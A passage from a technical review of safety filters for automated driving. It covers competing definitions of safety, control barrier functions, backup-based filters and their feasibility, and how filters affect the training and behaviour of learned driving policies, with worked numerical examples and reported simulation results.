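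A third definition limits risk instead of ruling out an event. Hess and colleagues summarise the approach of the industrial standards in a product that must stay below an acceptable level:

R × P(E) × P(C) × P(S)

- R is how often the hazardous behaviour occurs;
- P(E) is the probability that it leads to a critical event;
- P(C) is the probability that nobody can then control the event;
- P(S) is the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm.

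To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a car brakes hard needlessly once every 10,000 miles. If a vehicle is too close behind one time in 20, its driver fails to avoid a collision one time in five, and one such collision in ten causes a severe injury, then needless braking causes one severe injury every 10 million miles. Hess and colleagues argue that a safety filter mainly reduces P(C), because it keeps the car in states from which it can still avoid harm. This is true of obstacles ahead, but each needless intervention adds to R for the vehicles behind.

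Zheng and colleagues limit risk differently. They require the car to satisfy its safety conditions forever with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where the designer chooses the tolerance ε. But if a car has any constant chance of failing in each hour, however small, its chance of never failing shrinks to zero over time. In practice, ε therefore has to apply to a finite period, such as a trip or a year.

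The fourth definition is compliance with traffic rules. It covers closed lanes and stop signals, which the other definitions may miss, but as Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* argues, following "the letter of the law doesn't ensure low risk". Sometimes safety requires breaking a traffic rule. Under the fifth rule in Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a car must veer into the next lane to avoid an object that suddenly appears, even if this breaks rules about lane lines or shoulders, provided it causes no other collision.

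The definitions give different verdicts on the three highway cases:

| Case | No collision | No collision the car caused | Bounded risk | Traffic rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry hits the car braking for a box | Fails | Passes under RSS, as the lorry was too close | Depends how often it happens | Depends whether a box justifies hard braking |
| Car stops in a live lane and nobody hits it | Passes | Passes | Depends on traffic, visibility and time | Usually fails without an emergency |
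| Car enters a closed lane and hits nothing | Passes | Passes | Depends on speed and who is working there | Fails |

### Manheim's case for proving responsible driving

David Manheim, whose proposal Dietterich criticised for its reliance on perception, thinks the second definition is the right one to prove. His essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* (2024) starts from how people talk about human drivers. We call someone a safe driver even though another car could hit them, so a safe automated car should be one that doesn't cause harm, even if others could still harm it.

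Manheim builds the guarantee in layers. The bottom layer is a small operating-system kernel that engineers have proved free of certain faults, such as deadlocks, and that responds within a known time. The next layer is a set of sensors with measured failure rates and enough redundancy to limit how often the car misses something. RSS then supplies a formal definition of responsible driving. The learned driver stays unverified, but a safety filter made of simple, provable code restricts its output to what RSS allows. If every layer works as specified, the car has a bounded probability of causing an accident.

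Manheim wrote that such cars would "only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". One critic objected that even with working sensors, the car might underestimate how slippery the road was, or its software might misread the road layout. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions, including pedestrians who jump out and illegal acts by others. The critic also doubted that the car would be blameless, because it could drive recklessly near pedestrians if the assumptions about them were false. Manheim replied by pointing to passages in the RSS paper that require a car on a residential street to give way to pedestrians and to be able to stay at least 50 cm from them. But on a freeway, the software has to recognise that a lane is closed before it can expect people on foot there.

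Another critic argued that causes are hard to assign. If a car skids on oil that a saboteur poured, the saboteur is to blame. Blame is less clear if the oil came from a lorry that tipped over, or if the car skidded on ice that the city failed to salt. Courts settle such questions case by case, and the critic doubted that equations could cover enough of them.

The objection most relevant to filters is that the provable code must either restrict the learned driver so much that the car can't drive well or allow actions that nobody can prove safe. Manheim agreed that this is the hardest part but thought it solvable, because following distance and lane changes need only simple formulas and much of the rest is a matter of limiting speed. The results so far support both sides. Wang and Althoff's set-based filter caused no accidents even with random actions, but it found no safe plan from many positions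 that human drivers had been in.

Manheim also argued that critics' demand for a guarantee of no harm is absurd, because only a system that controlled everybody could meet it. This is a good answer to those critics, but it doesn't help with the closed lanes, where Waymo reported no collisions and California still judged the driving an imminent hazard. For a regulator, responsible driving evidently includes not creating the danger.

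### Writing traffic rules as formulas

If avoiding blame for collisions is not enough, designers can try to put the traffic rules themselves into the filter. The usual tool is temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, so that a formula can describe a whole drive instead of one moment. Zheng and colleagues write their general safety condition this way:

for every mode σ: always (if the mode is σ, then the state x is in X_σ)

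A mode is a discrete fact about the situation, such as whether a lane is open or closed, and X_σ is the set of states allowed in that mode. When a lane closes, the car's equations of motion stay the same, but the allowed set no longer includes that lane. An ordinary filter can then enforce the smaller set. In the reactive designs that Zheng and colleagues describe, the filter takes the mode as known, so the proof does not cover a car whose software treats a closed lane as open.

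Rules about stopping need an "until" condition. For example, a car that has stopped for a school bus must stay stopped until the bus turns off its flashing lights and retracts its stop arm. The formula is short and fairly unambiguous, yet NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that Waymo's cars sometimes moved off too early. Waymo updated the software, but NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after the update.

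A police officer's hand signals have the same logical form, but the car may not be able to see when the instruction ends. The second of Waymo's November recalls followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer and then briefly lost sight of the officer because something blocked its view. Waymo finished the update for that recall on 6 November.

Other rules contain words that only judgement can fill in. German law forbids drivers from braking hard without a compelling reason. In temporal logic this becomes:

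always (if the car brakes hard, then there is a compelling reason)

In a rule against braking hard without a compelling reason, an engineer can replace "hard" with a number, perhaps 4 m/s². "Compelling reason" needs a list that includes a child, excludes an empty box, and covers a closed box with unknown contents. Even with a complete list, designers must still decide which rule gives way when two conflict. They can rank the rules in advance, but a fixed ranking will sometimes be wrong. For example, crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry is usually sensible, but not on the approach to a blind bend.

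### Where formal guarantees run out

Zheng and colleagues surveyed planning for contingencies, by which they mean rare, sudden changes such as a sensor failure or an aggressive merge. They found that methods for handling physical hazards, such as a burst tyre, typically come with formal guarantees, while methods for handling unusual meanings and situations unlike the training data depend heavily on empirical testing. An example of an unusual meaning is a police car driving slowly across all the lanes, where the automated car has to infer why the police car is there.

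The form of the safety condition helps explain the difference. Designers know in advance that a tyre may burst or a vehicle may cut in, even if they don't know when, so they can give each event a mode and an allowed set. A situation nobody thought of has no mode. Every clause in the formula begins with "if the mode is σ", so when no listed mode applies, all the clauses are true and the formula is satisfied whatever the car does.

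Designers can add a mode that slows the car when the software doesn't recognise something. Waymo's June update similarly reduced speed in possible construction zones. Slowing down makes mistakes less severe, but slowing sharply for every odd shadow creates the same danger as braking for the box.

The standards rely on repeated correction. Hess and colleagues describe ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. Developers revise the specification and the operational design domain each time they discover such a hazard, but the process can't ensure that they find every hazard. Dietterich, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, similarly told Manheim that developers have to keep a system safe after release by watching for near misses, finding their causes and changing the design. Dietterich added that budget cuts and staff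 turnover are often the biggest threat to this work.

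## Whether a safe action still exists

A filter can only select actions the car can perform. Even if its constraint describes safe driving well, the car can reach a state where no available braking or steering satisfies the constraint.

### A barrier that demands too much braking

The time-gap filter can run into this problem at ordinary highway speeds. Suppose the car is doing 30 m/s and comes up behind a queue moving at 5 m/s, with 61 m to the last vehicle. With T = 2 s the minimum gap is 60 m, so h = 1 m and the state counts as safe. With k = 0.1 per second, the bound on the car's acceleration is

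u ≤ (5 − 30)/2 + (0.1/2)·1 = −12.45 m/s².

A car with good tyres on a dry road can brake at about 8 m/s². If it does so immediately, h changes at a rate of

dh/dt = 5 − 30 + 2·8 = −9 m/s.

As the car slows, h falls more slowly, reaching its minimum of about −4 m after 1.1 s. The car has about 22 m to spare if it keeps braking at 8 m/s² until it matches the queue's speed, and about 8 m if it eases off as soon as the filter's bound allows. It doesn't crash in either case, but the guarantee has failed even though the car started in a state that the rule counted as safe.

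The time-gap function is only a candidate barrier function, in the terms of *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026). It defines a safe set, but a valid barrier function must also leave the car a permitted action at every state in that set. This is hardest when h = 0, where the filter requires braking of (v − vₗ)/T. A car with maximum braking b can do this only if the closing speed is at most T·b, or 16 m/s in this example. The time-gap function is therefore valid in flowing traffic but not for a car approaching a jam.

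The remedy is to build the braking limit into the function. If the queue holds its speed and the closing speed is above T·b, the gap has to be at least

T·v + (v − vₗ − T·b)²/(2b).

The second term is 5 m in this example, but would be 36 m if the car could brake at only 4 m/s². The barrier that Hess and colleagues used for their braking car was also valid because full braking always satisfies its condition.

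*A Long-Duration Autonomy Approach to Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Beaver, 2024) turns the stopping distance into a limit on the closing speed, √(2b(s − γ)), where γ is the gap to keep at standstill. The resulting condition leaves out the leader's acceleration, so it can require too little braking when the leader brakes. The paper's simulation also let cars brake at 25 m/s², about three times what a real car can achieve.

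Researchers have known about input limits from the start. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) demonstrated their method on cruise control and lane keeping with limits on the actuators. Ten years later, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee wrote that no general method produces a valid barrier function under such limits.

### When constraints conflict

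Each action the car can perform corresponds to a point in a rectangle. The horizontal axis is steering, from full left to full right, and the vertical axis is braking, from none to full. Each constraint removes the points that violate it, and the filter picks from any that remain.

Suppose the car is doing 30 m/s and a stationary van is 50 m ahead. Stopping at 8 m/s² takes 56 m, so braking alone can't prevent a collision, and the van's constraint removes the middle of the rectangle from bottom to top. A strip remains on each side, because the car can move 2 m sideways in 1.6 s with a steady sideways acceleration of 1.5 m/s², just before it would reach the van. But a vehicle alongside, 1.7 m to the left, removes the left strip, and the edge of the lane, 0.85 m to the right, removes the right one, so no safe action remains.

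The car would have had a safe action under any two of these three constraints. It could have moved left if there were no vehicle alongside, moved right if there were no lane edge, or continued ahead if there were no van. A designer who tested the constraints one or two at a time would therefore not have found the problem.

A CBF filter can run out of actions even sooner. Each of its constraints is linear in the action, so it rules out all actions on one side of a straight line and cannot keep both the actions that pass the van on the left and those that pass it on the right. The filter therefore has to choose a side before it is clear which one will stay open.

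Constraints can also conflict over braking alone, as they did for the car with a box ahead and a lorry close behind. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) studies this pattern, in which several safety requirements place different bounds on the same direction of action.

Two linear constraints always have a common solution unless they push in exactly opposite directions or one of them doesn't depend on the action. In those cases, a short inequality determines whether a common solution exists. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, apply this test to one barrier condition and one input limit, for a cruise control whose commands take effect late. A car surrounded by traffic has many more constraints, and checking them two at a time would miss the conflict with the van. *Compatibility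 of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives conditions under which larger groups of constraints are compatible. It also notes that a common solution alone doesn't guarantee safety, because the proof also needs the functions involved to vary smoothly enough.

### What the software does when nothing fits

The usual fix is to let the filter break a condition for a penalty, as Shu and colleagues' highway planner did. With a slack variable δ, the time-gap filter's program becomes:

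minimise ½(u − û)² + ρ·δ²

subject to vₗ − v − T·u ≥ −k·h − δ, with δ ≥ 0 and u within the input limits.

This program always has a solution because δ can be as large as necessary. In the queue example, full braking requires δ = 8.9 m/s, so h may fall at 9 m/s instead of 0.1 m/s.

The weight ρ affects how hard this filter brakes. If the policy proposes to hold its speed, the filter delivers only a fraction 8ρ/(1 + 8ρ) of the braking that the condition requires. With ρ = 0.1, it brakes at 5.5 m/s² behind the queue, although the car could manage 8 m/s². With ρ = 1, it delivers eight ninths of the required braking, even when the car could deliver all of it. A very large weight makes this shortfall negligible.

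*Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that slack doesn't guarantee a safe action. Designers should at least not apply slack to the input limits. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) follows this approach: its filter may relax a learned barrier condition, but it can't issue a command beyond the physical limits.

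Designers can also rank the constraints and relax the least important one first. Near the van, the filter might let the car cross the lane edge if the shoulder is free. The guarantee then covers only the constraints that the filter never relaxes, and only if they can always be met together. In Beaver's system, each car has a time slot for crossing a junction, but keeping its distance from the car ahead takes priority. A car that can't do both requests a later slot and may stop while it waits.

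The simplest response is to brake as hard as possible. Behind the queue, no other action would have done better. But with the van 50 m ahead, full braking ends in a collision at 10 m/s that a swerve onto an empty shoulder would have avoided. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee describe an earlier safety layer for learned driving that makes an emergency stop whenever its optimization problem has no solution, but doesn't guarantee that the stop is safe.

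### Always keeping a way out

A filter is recursively feasible if having a permitted action now guarantees having one at every later step. An ordinary barrier condition doesn't ensure this because it constrains only the next step.

In a filter that works in time steps, the condition lets the margin shrink by at most a fraction λ per step. Suppose the margin is the distance to a stationary vehicle, a step lasts 0.1 s and λ is 0.1. At 30 m/s the car covers 3 m per step, so the filter does not brake until the margin falls to 30 m. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 75 m to stop, so it passes every check until it can no longer stop in time. With λ = 0.02 the filter would work at this speed, but it would start to brake 150 m away, twice the distance the car needs.

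Predictive filters use a terminal set to avoid running out of safe actions. If the terminal controller keeps the car inside that set, the filter can always extend its last plan by one step, so a search over the full horizon always succeeds. Wabersich and Zeilinger let the car leave the terminal set after reaching it, provided it keeps satisfying the constraints, so their filter sometimes has to shorten its horizon.

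A backup-based CBF builds the way out into the barrier function. In the version by Xu and colleagues, the backup manoeuvre is full braking to a standstill while steering along the middle of the route. For each constraint, B(x) is the smallest margin during that stop. For the braking car and its obstacle, B is simply the distance to spare, s − v²/10. The filter picks the action closest to the policy's that satisfies

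B(next state) ≥ (1 − λ)·B(present state).

If the car performs the backup, it follows a path whose smallest margin the filter has already computed, so B cannot fall and the backup always satisfies the condition. This holds for every other vehicle and both lane edges at once, so the constraints cannot conflict. If the van had been visible in time, this filter would have slowed the car while full braking was still enough.

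When several automated vehicles choose actions at the same moment, two might use the same free space. Xu and colleagues' filter compares the paths both vehicles would take while stopping and divides the spare room between them. The vehicle approaching the other gets the larger share. Each vehicle can then choose its action without knowing the other's.

The proof depends on these assumptions:

- every vehicle moves exactly as the kinematic model predicts, and the guarantee applies only at the sampling instants, 0.1 s apart;
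- the vehicles start in a state from which the backup works, and any vehicle that appears later leaves it working;
- all the vehicles are automated and cooperative, and they share their positions, speeds and routes without delay.

Low friction or a braking lag would violate the first assumption, because the backup would take longer than the filter predicts. The second assumption excludes the worst cut-ins, and the third excludes human drivers.

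Such proofs can also require a larger gap between vehicles than is needed for safety. *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* (2026) derives a minimum time gap for a line of vehicles with limited braking and engine power. The formula uses worst-case values throughout, and in simulation the vehicles stayed safe with a much shorter gap.

### Ten unsafe policies and eleven filters

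In November 2026, Xu and colleagues compared their filter with variants of it and with existing designs. They tested the filters on ten learned policies from an early stage of training, when the policies drove fast and crashed often. One map was a real roundabout with 16 vehicles, and the other was a real intersection with 12 vehicles and no traffic lights. Each policy had trained on only one of the two maps. Each policy drove three one-minute runs on each map, for a total of 60 runs per filter. The speed limit was 50 km/h (31 miles per hour), and the vehicles could brake at 6 m/s².

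| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that left the recoverable states | Fallbacks to full braking per 1,000 vehicle steps | Vehicles reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| One-step CBF (five versions) | 0.25 to 1.22 | 60 of 60 for each | – | 0.75 to 1.12 |
| Backup CBF with a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Backup CBF, spare room split in half | 0 | 4 of 60 | 4.7 | 1.21 |
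| Switch to the backup if the action fails the check | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Backup CBF on one central computer | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 | 1.21 |
| Backup CBF with rounded vehicle shapes | 0 | 0 of 60 | 6.9 | 1.20 |
| Xu and colleagues' full design | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

Only the backup-based filters prevented every collision. With four of the five one-step filters, most collisions were with lane boundaries, and with the fifth, most were with other vehicles. Every collision followed a step in which the filter's optimization problem had no solution. The one-step filters often had no permitted action left and needed slack in their constraints in 18% to 59% of all steps.

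Looking ahead mattered more for avoiding collisions than describing the vehicles' shapes exactly. With exact shapes but a one-step condition instead of the backup, the vehicles collided 0.61 times per km. With the backup and rounded shapes, they never collided, although the filter fell back on full braking about twice as often.

Two of the backup-based filters sometimes let the vehicles enter states from which the backup would have violated a constraint, by up to 1.21 m. There were no collisions, but the guarantee no longer held, as with the queue. The filter that switches straight to the backup never lost its guarantee, but it braked fully about 20 times as often as the full design.

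The absence of collisions is weaker evidence than it looks. The simulator moved the vehicles with the same equations that the filter used, and every vehicle cooperated, so the proof's assumptions held exactly. A collision would have pointed to a mistake in the proof or the code. The one-step filters' failures are more informative because they occurred under the same ideal conditions.

The team then continued training the ten policies on both maps with a filter running, for a total of 20 runs per method. Each policy lost reward whenever the filter changed its action. Policies trained with the full design had no collisions, compared with 2.29 per km for policies trained without a filter on their original reward. The fixed-horizon backup filter also prevented collisions but lost its guarantee in 19 of 20 runs.

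After training with the full design, the policies collided 0.04 times per km with the filter off, down from 0.89. Unfiltered training on the original reward reduced the rate only to 0.59. The number of vehicles reaching their exits also rose from 0.86 to 1.02 per second, so the policies hadn't just learned to stop. When switched back on, the filter changed 6.1% of their actions instead of 13.7%.

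Each vehicle's filter took about 13 milliseconds per step. Once there were 20 vehicles, a central computer running the filter for all of them took longer than the 100 milliseconds available.

### Restoring a lost guarantee

If a cut-in or a model error has already put the car outside its safe set, the filter needs to know how soon it can bring the car back. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control*, enlarge the safe set until it includes the car's present state, then shrink it back to its proper size by a deadline. If it shrinks at a steady rate, the shortest feasible deadline is

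T_min = r₀/σ_min,

where r₀ is the initial shortfall in h. For any state, the input limits allow h to rise only so fast, and σ_min is the lowest such rate in the enlarged set.

For the time gap, h can rise no faster than vₗ − v + T·b. Suppose a vehicle cuts in at the car's own speed and leaves the gap 30 m too short. Braking at 8 m/s² raises h at a rate of at least 16 m/s, so the car can recover within 1.9 s. If the designers allow only 2 m/s² for comfort, recovery takes up to 7.5 s. Behind the queue, the maximum rate is initially −9 m/s, so h falls even under full braking and can't begin to recover until the car has slowed to 21 m/s.

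The exact-time method by Chen and colleagues, also from March 2026, makes h follow a chosen curve back to zero. In a simulated car-following test, the car started 20 m behind a slower leader when it should have been 36 m behind, and had 15 s to recover. Control effort, measured as the sum of the squared accelerations, was about 25% lower than with one older recovery method and 65% lower than with another, because those methods corrected the gap sooner than necessary.

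In a roundabout simulation with heavy traffic, each car under an ordinary CBF controller spent an average of 0.73 time steps with no conflict-free merging order. The new method reduced this to 0.21, the same as one of the older methods.

### Safe but stuck

A filter can also keep a car safe but prevent it from making progress. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes a theoretical form of this problem. The filter can create resting points that the policy alone would not have, and nearby states converge to them.

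Suppose a robot's goal lies directly behind a round obstacle and its policy always proposes to drive straight at the goal. The filter chooses the permitted action closest to that proposal, which is to keep the same direction but go more slowly, so the robot stops in front of the obstacle. Going around would solve the problem, but that action differs more from the proposal. On a highway, a car whose policy always proposes to drive on at 30 m/s will stay behind a lorry doing 20 m/s, because the filter doesn't plan overtaking.

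Waiting on a slip road makes merging harder. If a car joins at 25 m/s and accelerates at 3 m/s², a vehicle behind it travelling at a steady 30 m/s gains only about 4 m before their speeds match. If the filter rejects gaps until the car has stopped at the end of the slip road, the car needs 10 s to reach 30 m/s, and the vehicle behind gains 150 m. A 2-second following distance adds 60 m, so the car needs 210 m of clear road behind it. In a lane carrying 1,500 vehicles an hour at random intervals, the average wait for such a gap is about 35 s, and the wait grows quickly as traffic increases.

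If a filter models vehicles as larger than they are, two vehicles in narrow lanes can also deadlock, each waiting for space that is already there. Overcautious settings slow traffic too. Xu and colleagues' filter had no collisions at any setting they tried, but 1.02 vehicles per second reached their exits at λ = 0.1, compared with 1.20 at λ = 0.5.

Good communication can remove much of the waiting. Xu and colleagues replaced the human drivers of 1,264 vehicles in recordings of the same roundabout with their filtered policies, over 115 km of driving. The median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 s, and there were no collisions. 2.0% of the vehicles stopped before entering, compared with 13.8% under human drivers. The ride was rougher, with about four times as much jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

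Most of the time saved came from accepting smaller gaps. Human drivers entered half the time when the approaching vehicle was 3.9 s away, while the policies did so at 1.4 s. The filter has no right-of-way rule, so a policy may enter whenever the vehicle already on the roundabout can still brake. In one case that vehicle had to slow from 8.8 to about 3 m/s. The entering policy could rely on it to slow down only because it was running the same filter and had broadcast its route.

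## How the filter and the learned policy affect each other

A filter's guarantee covers any policy, but a policy may not drive well with the filter attached. In training without a filter, the car performs the action û that the policy proposes, and its motion follows ẋ = f(x, û, d). With a filter φ, the car performs φ(x, û), and its motion follows ẋ = f(x, φ(x, û), d). Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, point out that a controller designed without regard to the filter will not choose the best actions for the filtered system.

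### States missing from the training data

An intervention can put the car in a situation the policy never encountered in training. For example, a policy may have learned from recordings of human drivers, who often accept a short gap after a cut-in. In busy traffic, a time-gap filter repeatedly slows the car to restore a 2 s gap, so the car travels more slowly than the surrounding traffic. The recordings probably contain few examples of this, so the policy's next proposals may be poor. This mismatch between training data and use is called distribution shift. It can also occur without a filter, as when a learned controller on Interstate 24 slowed down because the gap ahead was larger than any in its later training.

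In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a real robot arm. They trained two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, on 200 demonstrations per task. They then tested the models with an obstacle blocking the direct path. Both models hit the obstacle in every trial without a filter and in none with a CBF filter. But with the filter, one model completed each of its two tasks in only 5% of trials, down from 30% and 45%.

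The tasks were still possible. When the team replaced 150 of the 200 demonstrations with ones that took curved or offset paths, that model succeeded in 65% and 75% of trials with the filter on. Demonstrations of avoiding an obstacle raised the success rates to 75% and 90%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the differences are large. The equivalent for driving would be recordings that start from the awkward positions a filter puts the car in.

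### Chattering

A policy that keeps proposing actions the filter must override can cause chattering, in which control switches rapidly between the two. Suppose a policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s² whenever it has control, and a switching filter brakes at 5 m/s² whenever the car reaches the edge of the safe set. If the car ahead holds a constant speed, the following car's average acceleration has to be zero, so it spends a sixth of the time braking hard. Each switch changes the acceleration by 6 m/s², which is unpleasant for the passengers and confusing for the driver behind.

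A CBF filter brakes more gradually, but sampling and delay can still cause oscillation. A predictive filter can chatter too, because it usually keeps only the first action of its plan close to the policy's. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) describes a version that predicts the policy's next several actions and minimises the corrections to all of them. It can then make a small correction early to avoid a series of larger ones. On a small drone flying near a boundary, predicting ten steps ahead reduced the average oscillation from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. The policy's actions are harder to predict in traffic because they depend on what other drivers do.

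### Training with the filter running

The simplest arrangement adds the filter only at deployment. The policy learns nothing about the filter, which leads to the problems above but also keeps the policy from depending on it. If the filter fails, the car drives as it would have without one, with the same crash rate.

The second arrangement also runs the filter during training, so the policy learns from the system it will control. In theory, this need not reduce performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that the best policy for the filtered system earns as much long-run reward as the best safe policy. A perfect least restrictive filter passes every safe action unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available. It also replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so no policy can earn more reward by proposing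 unsafe actions.

The proof requires the same filter in training and deployment, and a training algorithm that converges. It also requires the filter to protect the largest possible safe set, which nobody can compute for a car in traffic. With a more cautious filter, the policy can at best learn to drive well within a smaller safe set.

This theorem does not guarantee that the policy is safe without the filter. In the earlier example, the time-gap filter limits the car's acceleration to −2 m/s². Whether the policy proposes holding speed or accelerating at 3 m/s², the car brakes at 2 m/s² and the policy receives the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. Training therefore does not teach the policy to prefer the less dangerous proposal.

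Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, tested what happens when the filter is gone. They trained policies to steer a simulated point robot around obstacles to a goal, and ran each in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Not reported | 51.4% |
| With filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| With barrier reward | Not reported | 91.9% |
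| With filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with the filter did worse without it than a policy trained without one. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, found a more extreme case with three simulated robots crossing a space with four obstacles. When the filter was removed after training, the robots all reached their goals, but 98.3% of episodes included a collision.

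One cause is action aliasing, in which the training algorithm gave unsafe proposals credit for the filter's good results. The other is that the filter prevented every near-collision, so the training data contained no examples of recovering from one.

A filter can also fail while running, for instance if the road is more slippery than its model assumes. A policy that relies on the filter is then more dangerous than one that keeps a safe distance on its own, because it spends more time at the edge of the safe set, where small model errors cause violations. The Nashville cruise control relied on its filter in this way, though by design rather than through training.

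### Putting the barrier into the reward

The third arrangement trains the policy to avoid proposing unsafe actions. Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, tested an early form of this in simulated car following, with the lead car driving at 17 to 40 m/s. Their "safety cages" were simple rules that imposed a minimum amount of braking when the time gap fell to 1.6 s or the time to collision fell to 2.5 s. Each step that broke a rule reduced the policy's reward by 0.1.

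A policy trained without safety cages crashed 30 times during training, and one trained with them never crashed. Kuutti and colleagues then ran each policy for about ten hours with the cages off, and neither crashed. The shortest time gap was 1.69 s for the policy trained with cages and 1.53 s for the other, although the other policy's smallest gap in metres was slightly larger. Training with the cages helped a much smaller network more. That network crashed in all 120 test runs after ordinary training and in none after training with the cages.

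These policies didn't come to depend on the cages, perhaps because the main reward was highest at a 2 s gap. A policy that kept that gap would rarely have triggered a rule that began at 1.6 s.

Yang and colleagues use the barrier condition itself. Their extra reward is

min(dh/dt + αh, 0) + exp(−‖û − u‖²/σ²) − 1,

where dh/dt is the rate of change under the policy's proposal û, u is the filtered action, and σ sets how quickly the second penalty grows. Both penalties are zero when the filter would leave the proposal alone. The policy can therefore distinguish a slightly unsafe proposal from a very unsafe one, even though the filter turns both into the same action. Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot this way, and it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter.

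In a crowded space, this reward can make a policy too cautious. When Gadipudi and colleagues added it to the training of their three robots, the share of episodes with a collision fell from 98.3% to 44%, but the share of robots reaching their goals also fell, from 100% to 11%. They explain that the reward penalises approaching any constraint too quickly, and every route through the crossing approaches one. A car in dense traffic is also close to several constraints most of the time.

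Their own method generates artificial near-collision states, calculates what the filter would do in each, and trains the policy to do the same. The policy learns the rest of its behaviour only from actions the filter allowed. After this training, the robots had no collisions when run without the filter, and 93% reached their goals. When 16 robots used the policy trained with three, 7% of episodes had a collision, compared with every episode for policies trained without the artificial states. The team also proved a bound on the chance of collision for robots with very simple dynamics, but it holds only if the artificial states cover those the robots later encounter.

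Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, trained connected vehicles at a simulated model-scale intersection with a barrier reward and no filter. At each step they checked the policy's action against the barrier condition. They penalized the action only if it violated the condition, in proportion to the violation, up to a maximum penalty of one.

The score for a minute of driving was the number of vehicles that reached their exits, minus the number of collisions and a small penalty for rough driving. With the best settings, the barrier reward scored 8.5, compared with 4.5 for a reward based on distance and 7.7 for one based on time to collision. Averaged over all the settings tried, the scores were 7.2, −2.8 and −2.3 respectively, so the main advantage of the barrier reward may be that it is easier to tune. Because the score combines exits and collisions, 8.5 doesn't show that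 the vehicles never crashed.

A policy trained with a barrier reward should lose less when the filter fails, but it still has no safety guarantee, for the same reason that a learned barrier function has none. Even Yang and colleagues' best policy failed in 7.3% of layouts with the filter removed.

### When the policy has two good options

Suppose a car comes up behind a slow lorry on a three-lane highway, and the policy gives a 55% probability to passing on the right and 45% to passing on the left. If there is a vehicle in the right lane, the closest action the filter permits may be to stay behind the lorry, even if the left lane is free, because moving left differs more from the policy's first choice than slowing down does. Averaging the two options would be worse, because it would steer the car towards the back of the lorry.

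Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, give the filter all of the policy's options at once. Each option m has a probability αₘ, an intended trajectory μₘ, and a covariance Σₘ that describes how far the car may reasonably stray from it. The filter searches for the trajectory x that minimises

−log Σₘ αₘ·N(x; μₘ, Σₘ),

subject to the equations of motion, the input limits and the safety constraints. N is the bell-shaped normal distribution, and the large Σ adds up the options. With one option, this is the usual search for the nearest safe trajectory. With several, the cost has a valley around each, so the filter can choose the left lane if the right one is blocked.

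The new filter was tested on a simulated car that could park in any of four places. In half of the 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the side the policy initially preferred. With a two-second horizon, the new filter parked the car in 99 scenarios. A filter that followed only the most probable option succeeded in all 50 scenarios without the wall and none of the 50 with it. A third filter, which corrected each option separately and then picked the best result, succeeded in 17 scenarios, all without the wall. None of the three filters allowed a collision.

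The new filter took about 80 milliseconds per step, compared with 237 to 351 for the one that corrected four options separately. This is just fast enough for 100-millisecond steps. But the car never exceeded 3 m/s, and nothing else moved. The filter has no terminal safe set and is not recursively feasible, so on a highway it might steer the car into the left lane and then have no safe way to continue. The solver can also miss the best trajectory because the cost function has several local minima.

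### Caution that depends on confidence

A cautious filter wastes time when the policy is driving well, while a permissive one leaves little room for errors in the filter's own model. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) adjusts the filter's caution according to the policy's confidence. Borquez and Fisac simulated small racing cars with a policy that had learned on tracks with gentle left-hand bends, and tested the policy on tracks with sharp bends in both directions.

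A network trained to compress and reconstruct the policy's lidar scans measures confidence. It reconstructs unfamiliar scans less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error indicates low confidence. The filter, a backup-based control barrier function (CBF), lets the safety margin shrink by at most 8% per step when confidence is lowest and 55% when it is highest. Every limit in this range is safe if the filter's model is correct.

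| Filter | Normal grip: laps completed of 60 | Normal grip: lap time | Low grip: laps completed of 60 | Low grip: lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 23.6 s | 0 | – |
| Always cautious (8%) | 60 | 31.4 s | 60 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive (55%) | 60 | 30.4 s | 48 | 31.9 s |
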